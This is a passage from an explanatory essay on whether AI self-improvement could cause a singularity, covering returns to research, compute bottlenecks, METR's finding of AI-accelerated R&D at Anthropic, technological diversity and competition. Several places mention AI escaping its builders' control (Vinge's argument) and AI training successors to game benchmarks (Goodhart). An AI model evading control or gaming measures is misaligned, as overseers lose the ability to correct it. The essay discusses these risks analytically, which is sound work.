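| 1st | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2nd | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 10 months | 1.9 years |
| 5th | 3.3 years | 9.9 years | 6 months | 3.7 years |
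| 10th | 14.5 years | 53.5 years | 3 months | 5.4 years |
| 20th | about 280 years | about 1,100 years | 17 days | 6.5 years |

With r = 1.3, the formula reaches infinity after 6.8 years. If a were 0.5 and r stayed at 1.3, it would take 13 years, so duplicated work delays a runaway but doesn't prevent it. The same condition applies to Solomonoff's series, because r is above 1 exactly when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

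Feedback that eventually fades could still cause an upheaval. Suppose people had been doubling A every year, and the AI systems that replace them initially do ten times as much research. The first doubling then takes five weeks. If r = 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but the first eight still take only 2.8 years in total.

### How large are the returns?

Research on chips has had very high returns. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort grew 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about 5 doublings of density, so r was about 5. Computing power still did not run away, because the researchers were people and their number did not grow in proportion to the number of transistors. The value of r determines whether progress runs away only once a technology supplies its own researchers.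 AI software might do that, and a company can install better software on chips it already owns.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies this test to software. It estimates r at about 1.4 for computer vision, meaning that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. A preliminary analysis suggested a somewhat higher figure for language models.

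Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a value of about 1 for language models. "Recursive self-improvement" means AI improving AI. They measure software by its algorithmic efficiency, which triples when developers need only a third as much training compute to reach the same ability. In their calculation, both efficiency and research effort (staff and the chips used for experiments) tripled every year.

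The other efficiency estimates they list give very different values of r. The table shows r for each, keeping their assumption that research effort tripled every year. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
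| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole training process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole training process | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, but not all of those employees are researchers. If effort only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, r would be 1.6.

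Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually calculate it as the part of a model's improvement that extra training compute does not explain. An error in the compute estimate therefore causes an error in r, and companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may also have come from better training data, which AI systems doing research might not be able to produce.

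### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

Automated AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. Automated researchers could therefore have to wait for experiments, as Hutter's argument about faster minds suggests.

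In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect that, soon after AI can do all AI research, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The stock of chips might stay the same, but better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency triples, the same chips can run three times as many experiments of a given size.

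This argument depends on how large the experiments must be. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing, cheaper training does not increase the number of useful experiments they can run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research. The number they wanted is the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula that gives equal weight to labour, L, and experiment compute, E, is

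R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here R is total research effort. If labour increases a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, the result depends heavily on σ.

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, adding labour without adding compute can raise research output only up to a limit. Whitfill and Wu's main model suggested that labour and compute were good substitutes, which would let AI research speed up without more chips. When they adjusted the model for the growing compute needs of experiments at the scale of the best models, σ fell to about 0. They had little data on research compute and wages. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

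Software progress could also need more compute because some algorithms help only large models. The table of efficiency estimates provides some support for this, since pretraining progress is much faster for the largest models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T also increases. However, they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms for large models because they needed them, and might have looked for different ones if the stock of chips had been fixed.

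People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. In this model, efficiency gains let a company run more AI labour on the same chips, but that extra labour soon has to wait for humans to do their tasks. For research to keep accelerating, AI must also become able to do more of those tasks. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it cannot show whether they would stop the acceleration first.

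Davidson thinks that once AI can do all the research, the feedback will more likely than not produce a large burst of progress before it runs out. He and Tom Houlden estimated the size of this burst, allowing for diminishing returns, duplicated work and an upper limit on how good software can get. They guess that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including the gains from extra compute. Both figures depend on their judgements about uncertain inputs.

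### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues also worked out how much AI has to help before progress can sustain its own acceleration. The product of three numbers has to exceed 1: r, how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's capability, and how much a gain in capability raises research effort.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures a model's capability by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. If r equals 1, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, or the next doubling of efficiency will take longer than the last. This requires about 15% more research effort for every point.

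The actual figure comes from comparing two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that a third model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, because the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. On a logarithmic scale, this is 56% of the strength needed for runaway progress.

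The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain an overestimate. Making researchers more productive also raises total research effort proportionally less, because experiments need chips too. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would amount to 4% per point.

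The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency really grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, below the 9%. If it grows 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon, especially because each point seems to be worth more than before.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses the same kind of model and concludes that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. With the threshold at 15%, this implies that those 16 points raised total research effort only 1.3- to 1.6-fold, which is plausible if staff exaggerate their gains and experiments are scarce. Naam argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be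 needed just to stop progress from slowing. He still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology, and he concedes that forecasters have often underestimated it.

Revenue from AI could also help sustain the acceleration. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the models further. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues' model that includes this economic feedback, its strength is added to that of the software feedback. If software contributed 0.56, the economic feedback would need to contribute another 0.44 to sustain the acceleration. Nobody has good estimates of the economic feedback, and it would work more slowly because chips and power stations take time to build.

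### Has AI progress sped up?

The scores of publicly released models show little sign of a continuing acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen faster since 2024 than before, but at a roughly steady 14 or 15 points a year. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Mythos Preview had reached at least that level by spring 2026. The measure can no longer show whether the newest models are improving faster.

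For about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026, METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI research there had accelerated. In the main measurement, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

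METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the increase in pace, and thought that AI had caused most of it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives METR's estimate of AI's share as 80%, with substantial uncertainty. If that estimate is right, the other causes would have raised the pace by only about a fifth.

The public record looks different because it leaves out unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, at Mythos, with no other change of pace. That explanation no longer fits once the chart includes Anthropic's newest internal models. Outsiders may take months to see an acceleration that a company's staff already know about.

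The companies have released other figures, most of which they produced themselves. The table includes METR's measurement for comparison.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | 80% | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | up about 8-fold | Anthropic |
| Research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers, April 2026 | 64% | Anthropic |
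| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent running coding models, over six months to July 2026 | up 100-fold | OpenAI |
| Productivity with Anthropic's best internal model | about 12-fold | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls and interviews |
| Growth of Anthropic's index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The figures about code exaggerate AI's contribution to research. By Brooks's formula, automating all coding would at most double the output of a researcher who spent half their time coding. OpenAI's figure shows that the company thinks it worthwhile to use far more chips for AI coding, but the figure measures research inputs, not output.

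Self-reported productivity is also weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The 12-fold figure has similar problems. Still, staff reported twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People may exaggerate consistently, which would make the trend more reliable than the level.

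Given that trend, a doubling of research effort meets Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold if the models improved by no more than about 4.5 points in the meantime. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling researchers' productivity raises research effort only 1.4-fold, so the limit falls to about 2.25 points. Anyone with the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models could make this comparison.

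### Can outsiders trust the finding?

The main weakness of METR's report is that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration, or most of the other signs of it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

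According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

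Salvaggio points out that the report came out about two weeks before Anthropic planned to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may pay more for a company whose product improves itself. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

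METR thought that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets if AI plausibly makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation behind its report, read the report as showing that a sustained doubling of the pace had already happened.

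*Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post by an OpenAI employee, describes another objection, that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on compute, which has grown even faster than the progress. METR's statement about compute answers only part of this objection because it concerns the compute used to train models. A company can also speed up research by buying chips to run experiments or AI researchers. If progress depends on adding those chips ever faster, it is not self-sustaining in the sense the runaway condition requires.

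### Will the acceleration continue?

Cotra (2026) gives the strongest reading of METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She argues that AI must have sped up human researchers far more than twofold to double the overall pace of progress, because some progress comes from growth in training compute, which did not accelerate. If better algorithms normally account for half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total pace.

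Labour is also only one input to better algorithms. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This means the equivalent of each researcher doing ten days of work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, since large teams duplicate and delay one another's work.

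Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, but the agreement depends on her model, in which the square root corresponds to a σ of 1. With σ at 0.5 and the weights used earlier, no amount of extra labour could more than double research output, so it could not have tripled progress in algorithms. If AI labour caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, a strict shortage of compute for experiments cannot have been holding research back. If it was, Anthropic must have found extra compute, and AI caused less of the acceleration.

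Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if AI keeps compounding its own gains. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* makes a similar extrapolation but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

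However, progress can speed up for a while whatever the value of r. As AI takes over more of the work, research gets faster because machines replace slower people, but this acceleration ends once all the work is automated. After that, r determines whether progress speeds up further or slows down. People still direct the research at Anthropic, so the doubled pace comes at least partly from this one-time transition. One year at the new rate is too short to show whether progress has shifted to faster exponential growth or begun to grow hyperbolically.

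AI has also not yet taken over the whole research process. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

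The people closest to the work expect that soon. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Outside forecasters were more cautious in August 2025, when METR asked them how likely the growth rate of effective compute (training compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) was to triple by 2029. Experts gave a median chance of 20%, and people with a record of accurate forecasting gave 8%. The acceleration that METR has since reported is a reason to raise those forecasts, though a doubling at one company is a smaller change than the one the forecasters were asked to predict.

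### Better at AI research, or better at everything?

METR's finding covers "well-specified tasks", where the result can be checked by a computer or against a clear rule. AI research includes many of these, such as making a training program run faster, but it also involves choosing which problems are worth a year's work, which is much harder to score.

Cunningham and colleagues consider whether runaway progress could be confined to a few fields. AI might get steadily better at improving algorithms, and those algorithms might make it better still at that task, but not much better at other work, such as running a hospital. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while economic growth barely changed. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything, and expect it to show first in mathematics, games and software, as results in programming contests already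 suggest.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) questions whether automated AI research would lead to a machine that is superhuman in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. AI systems that train their successors to score well on benchmarks might produce models that excel mainly at benchmarks. A narrow system could still discover something more general, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, and the acceleration would then spread to other fields.

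Even within AI research, progress may come in spurts. If AI can improve only one of two training steps that each use half the compute, it can cut the total compute by at most half. A program that already runs its chips at 50% of their maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. After each spurt, progress slows until AI can help with whatever is now limiting it.

Companies could settle much of this by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of recent models, how companies divide research budgets between people and different uses of chips, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. The best test of the compute bottleneck would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and chips and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. A much cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they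 would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

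## Would a growing variety of technology prevent a singularity?

More variety would not by itself prevent a singularity. Specialised technologies can speed up one another's development, because each new one gives inventors more to work with. They can also hold one another back when a project has to wait for its slowest part. The effect of variety therefore depends on how the technologies interact, so counting them is not enough to predict it.

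### Four possible combinations

Technology can converge or diversify with or without runaway progress. So even if AI splits into many specialised systems, as Kelly expects, a runaway is still possible, although people who expect such a split often conclude that there will be none.

| | Runaway progress | No runaway progress |
|---|---|---|
| Technology converges | One general AI designs a better one, which designs a better one still, as Good imagined | Most computers come to use similar CPUs, which people keep improving |
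| Technology diversifies | Separate AI systems design chips, write software and plan experiments, and each helps to improve the others | Many specialised machines each improve for a while and then level off |

CPUs have already converged on one kind of chip without runaway progress. Standardisation funded rapid improvement, but people still had to do the research.

A runaway among specialists is hypothetical, but the mathematics is simple. Suppose one AI system can only design chips and another can only write software. Let x and y be their abilities, and suppose each system improves faster when either of them gets better:

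dx/dt = kxy and dy/dt = kxy

If x and y start equal, they stay equal, so both equations become dx/dt = kx², the rule for hyperbolic growth with ε = 1. If both start at 1 and k is 0.25, the formula reaches infinity after four years, as it did for a single quantity, even though neither system can do the other's job. If the software system stops improving, y stays constant and chip design improves only exponentially.

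### How variety can speed up invention

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist Brian Arthur argued that people invent things by combining earlier inventions, and that each new invention can become part of later ones. An incandescent light bulb, for example, combines electricity, a filament, a glass bulb and an inert gas. If Arthur is right, diversification gives inventors more parts to combine. Two parts make one pair, 100 make 4,950, and 1,000 make almost half a million.

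*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) tested this account on US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label what is new in each invention with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. One code, for instance, stands for using superconductors above a certain temperature in measuring devices. The researchers treated each code as a building block and each set of codes as a combination.

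Of the patents studied, 77% had at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. Examiners added new codes much more slowly after about 1870, while new combinations of codes kept pace with the number of patents. Throughout the period, about 60% of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used.

This supports Arthur's claim that inventors mostly recombine what exists. It is weaker evidence that variety leads to faster progress, because the study did not measure how useful the inventions were, and a new combination of codes may be trivial. The patents also do not show runaway growth. Their number grew roughly exponentially, which is slower than if inventions appeared in proportion to the number of possible pairs. In that case, doubling the stock of inventions would quadruple the rate of invention.

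#### Testing as the limit

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, proposed a reason why such growth need not explode. In his model, researchers combine pairs of existing ideas, much as plant breeders cross varieties. Each attempt takes resources and may fail. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* recounts Weitzman's own example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials in his search for a light bulb filament.

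Suppose there are initially 100 ideas and 1% of the pairs lead to a useful new idea. The table compares researchers who can test every new pair within a year to those who can test only 5,000 pairs a year.

| Year | Ideas, if researchers test every pair | Ideas, with 5,000 tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 212 | 200 |
| 4 | 624 | 300 |
| 6 | about 21,000 | 400 |

The two groups are almost level after two years. By year six, the second group has nearly 50,000 pairs waiting for a test, so extra variety only makes the queue longer. Weitzman concluded that people's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth, since potential ideas are always plentiful. In his model, the resources for testing come from the economy's output, so testing capacity grows with the economy, and growth settles at a steady percentage rate.

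The patent codes are consistent with this. They can be paired in about 13 billion ways, not counting larger combinations, and inventors have tried only a tiny fraction of those pairs.

Even unlimited testing might not cause runaway growth, because the best of many combinations may be only slightly better than the best of a few. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) showed that the number of combinations can grow explosively while the economy grows only exponentially. For example, if the quality of combinations follows an exponential distribution, in which better ones are rarer, the quality of the best is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number tried. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand combinations and 20 allow about a million, but the best of the million would be only about twice as good as the best of the thousand.

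#### Inventions that go out of date

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, modelled inventions that become less useful as they age. They measured an invention's age by the number of inventions made since. In one version of the model, an invention's usefulness for new combinations is inversely proportional to its age raised to the power γ. If every invention combines two earlier ones, the number of inventions reaches infinity at a finite date only when γ is less than 0.5.

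In another version, old inventions become useless much faster, so only a roughly constant number of recent ones are worth combining. Growth looks hyperbolic at first but ends up linear, with the same number of new inventions every year. Whether a diverse technology has a singularity can therefore depend on how long its inventions stay useful.

Solé and colleagues did not fit their model to real data, and the evidence on how inventions age is mixed. Youn and colleagues found that 89% of all technology codes appeared on patents filed since 2000, so old building blocks rarely disappear. But inventors cite a patent less as it ages. If old inventions remain useful, something else must have kept growth from exploding, and a shortage of testing is a good candidate.

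### How variety can slow progress

Brooks's formula for programming tools assumes that part of the work disappears. A more general rule, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, also covers work that only gets faster. If a share p of the work runs s times faster, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole job as

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and 90 hours of the work can be done 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 hours, but the rest still takes ten, so the whole job takes 10.9 hours, only about 9.2 times as fast as before.

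| Share of the work that speeds up | Speed-up of the whole job if that share runs 100 times faster | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

Robb Lutton, whose company sold image-processing software to printers, described a case like this in a comment on *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a blog post by Quiggin. Processors were supposedly doubling in speed every two years, but his customers' work doubled in speed only about once a decade. Memory and disks had improved more slowly, and the files were very large.

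Research that needs physical experiments faces the same limit. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of design and analysis and six years of trials. If AI does the design and analysis 100 times faster, the drug still takes just over six years.

Variety makes such delays more likely when a project needs every one of its parts. If each part has a 10% chance of being impossible to speed up, a project with ten independent parts has a 65% chance of containing at least one such part, and a project with 30 has a 96% chance. But variety makes progress more likely when the parts are alternatives. If ten independent research methods each have a 10% chance of becoming much faster, there is a 65% chance that at least one will, and researchers can switch to it. A battery company, for example, can choose among many materials, but whichever it chooses must still pass its safety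 tests.

Diversification can also slow progress by splitting research funding. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* warns that dividing computing into fast and slow lanes may slow its overall improvement, because fewer customers would share the cost of improving CPUs.

#### Progress outside computing

In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that digital technology has done little to speed up progress in the physical world. About 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, about 20 in 1970 and slightly under six now. He concludes that most of the progress came before the digital age.

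In percentage terms, however, his figures show almost no slowdown. Infant mortality fell by about 2.3% a year from 1900 to 1970 and by about 2.2% a year afterwards. These figures are better evidence that computers did not accelerate progress. The number of transistors on a chip has grown more than a hundred-million-fold since 1971, yet infant mortality has kept falling at about its old rate. But those computers could not do medical research by themselves, so the figures are much weaker evidence about machines that can.

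### Quiggin's knife-edge

Quiggin's argument is about how much cheap computing people want. He developed it in his 2005 post and in *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He republished the review in October 2026 and considered its section on demand the most relevant to the current debate about AI and economic growth.

He saw two ways in which Moore's law could continue. In one, computers mostly do the same things as before at almost no cost. Computing then contributes less and less to economic growth, because making something nearly free even cheaper saves very little. In the other, computing takes over more and more of the economy, and each activity it takes over starts to improve as fast as computing does. His example was communications, where he said productivity grew 4% or 5% a year for decades, then jumped to 70% a year around 1990.

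The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is the percentage increase in the amount people buy when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and computing's share of the economy rises. If it is below 1, the share falls. The table shows the effect of halving the price every two years for 20 years, with everything else in the economy unchanged.

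| Elasticity | Increase in computing bought | Change in spending on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32-fold | falls to one thirty-second |
| 0.9 | 512-fold | halves |
| 1 | 1,024-fold | none |
| 1.1 | 2,048-fold | doubles |
| 1.5 | about 33,000-fold | rises 32-fold |

If computing started at 5% of the economy, an elasticity of 1.5 would raise its share to an impossible 160%. Before that happened, the elasticity would have to fall or the economy grow much faster. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because the economy keeps growing at its usual 3% or so only if the elasticity stays very close to 1.

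He suggested that it might stay there because many problems resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvements need exponentially more computing. His review mistakenly called such problems "polynomial", and he accepted a reader's correction, but the argument does not depend on that word. Computing's share could also look stable without an elasticity of exactly 1, since at 0.9 or 1.1 the share only halves or doubles in 20 years.

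In a new introduction, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), Quiggin applied the argument to AI. He wrote that if superintelligent agents become a reality, AI will grow fast enough to take over the economy. Or it may transform programming and mathematics but leave many other fields largely unchanged, and then investors will lose most of the money they have put into giant data centres. In November 2026 he found the second outcome slightly more plausible, but thought nobody could be sure.

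Past elasticity is a poor guide to this choice because it reflects what computers could do at the time. A machine that can run a laboratory as well as analyse the results has more uses than one that can only analyse them, so people might buy far more computing at the same price. Low demand from ordinary customers would not necessarily stop a runaway in AI research, since AI companies could use the cheap computing themselves, but it would leave them with less revenue to pay for it.

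### Can AI speed up the slow parts too?

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of the job stays the same. Suppose a research project takes nine years of thinking and one year of experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes 1.09 years, a 9.2-fold speedup. Suppose AI also chooses experiments so well that researchers need only a tenth as many, which cuts the total experiment time to 0.1 years. The project then takes 0.19 years, a 53-fold speedup over the original.

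AI can already shorten some experimental work. A biologist who trusts AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's shape may not need to measure it in a laboratory. Robots could run more experiments at once, and better simulations could replace some of them. But a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however many trials run at once. To shorten it, researchers would need an early sign that reliably predicts survival, and they would first have to follow some patients long enough to confirm that it does.

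AI research has fewer steps of this kind. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics AI already excels at. This comparison leaves out the chips that AI researchers need for their experiments. The article also reports an estimate by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Neither the need for chips nor the difficulty of finding ideas comes from the variety of technology in the wider economy.

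### Which singularity does variety count against?

The argument from variety is weakest against Good's intelligence explosion. His argument requires machines that keep improving machine intelligence, which could be one general system or several specialised ones. Slow progress in medicine or housebuilding would not stop those improvements. To show that variety prevents an intelligence explosion, a sceptic would have to identify a step that AI research needs and AI cannot speed up, such as building chip factories, and show that better software cannot make up for the delay.

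Variety also does not restore people's ability to predict the future, which Vinge thought they would lose. A forecaster in a diverse economy must still guess which fields will suddenly accelerate and how their inventions will combine. Slow physical work makes some things easier to foresee, such as how many power stations will open next year, but it does not help anyone predict how a superhuman AI would use the electricity.

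The argument is strongest against Kurzweil's expectation that technology as a whole will accelerate. The merger of people and machines he predicts depends on medicine as well as computing, and medical devices need years of testing in living bodies. If some essential steps remain slow, computing could advance quickly while medicine, transport and construction improve much more gradually. That could delay his singularity by decades without ruling it out. Even so, if 90% of the work in those fields became 100 times faster and the rest stayed at its current speed, they would make about nine years' progress in one.

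## Could people prevent a singularity by choice?

People could probably delay a singularity, and the history of technology does not rule out preventing one. Governments have kept some technologies rare or unused for decades, but these either offered little advantage or needed materials that inspectors could track. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their AI work, though only for days or weeks. By early December neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to limit how capable AI could become.

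### Vinge's argument from competition

In its strongest sense, "inevitable" means that a singularity would happen whatever people decided. Vinge came close to claiming this in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that advances in automation give their owners an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able, so competition would push developers towards the more dangerous version.

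The argument that competition would keep people from preventing a singularity is persuasive about small steps. A company that turns down a slightly better AI system may lose customers at once, while the danger from that one step seems slight. Many such steps could lead to a machine that nobody would have chosen to build.

The argument from competition is less persuasive about the final step, building a superhuman machine, because Vinge also thought that nobody could keep such a machine confined. If its builders are sure to lose control of it, they gain little by being first, and a government that understood this would have a selfish reason to stop. Competition therefore pushes people to take the final step only if they expect to keep control or cannot tell how close they are to it.

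Vinge thought people could influence how the singularity began, but not whether it happened. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that "we are the initiators".

### Does every possible technology arrive eventually?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general claim, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He proposed that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

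The conjecture has no deadline, and over a long enough period even a small yearly chance becomes a near certainty if it stays constant. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody builds a superintelligence, the chance that somebody has built one is 63% after a century and over 99.99% after a thousand years. But if the yearly chance starts at 1% and shrinks by a fiftieth each year, perhaps because treaties get stronger, the total chance never rises above about 39%.

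If Bostrom's conjecture is right, people can't permanently avoid one valuable technology while they go on developing everything else, because his condition is about development as a whole. That is plausible for a technology that many people can build cheaply, but no finite period of history could confirm it.

Even if the conjecture is true, people can affect the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom recommended speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. A 30-year delay could matter a great deal if researchers used it to learn how to control the machine.

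### Inventions with several inventors

Much of the historical case for inevitability comes from inventions that several people made independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus and the telephone. They argued that an invention follows once a society has the earlier inventions it depends on and enough able people. Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people was the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries have only one name attached because other researchers gave up when they saw somebody had beaten them to it.

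Kelly took the idea further in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010). If history ran again, he argued, people would still invent the telephone, whatever their political system, though they might choose a different voltage or kind of owner for the network. He thought bans could only delay a technology in some places for a while, and he expected human cloning to arrive despite them. He considered telephones inevitable but rejected the idea of a superhuman AI, because he believed that technology tends to become more diverse and specialised.

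Chance can produce many of these coincidences. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price (1963) imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. The table compares the result with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined.

| People who reach for the same apple, or make the same discovery | Apples, by chance | Discoveries in Merton's sample |
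|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | left out |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The match is close, except that the largest coincidences are more common than chance predicts. Yet in Price's model, over a third of the apples go unpicked. A world with many simultaneous inventions could likewise have many inventions that everyone has missed so far, and a list of successful inventions would not reveal them. Later generations may still find them, so the model is better evidence that inventions can come late than that they may never come.

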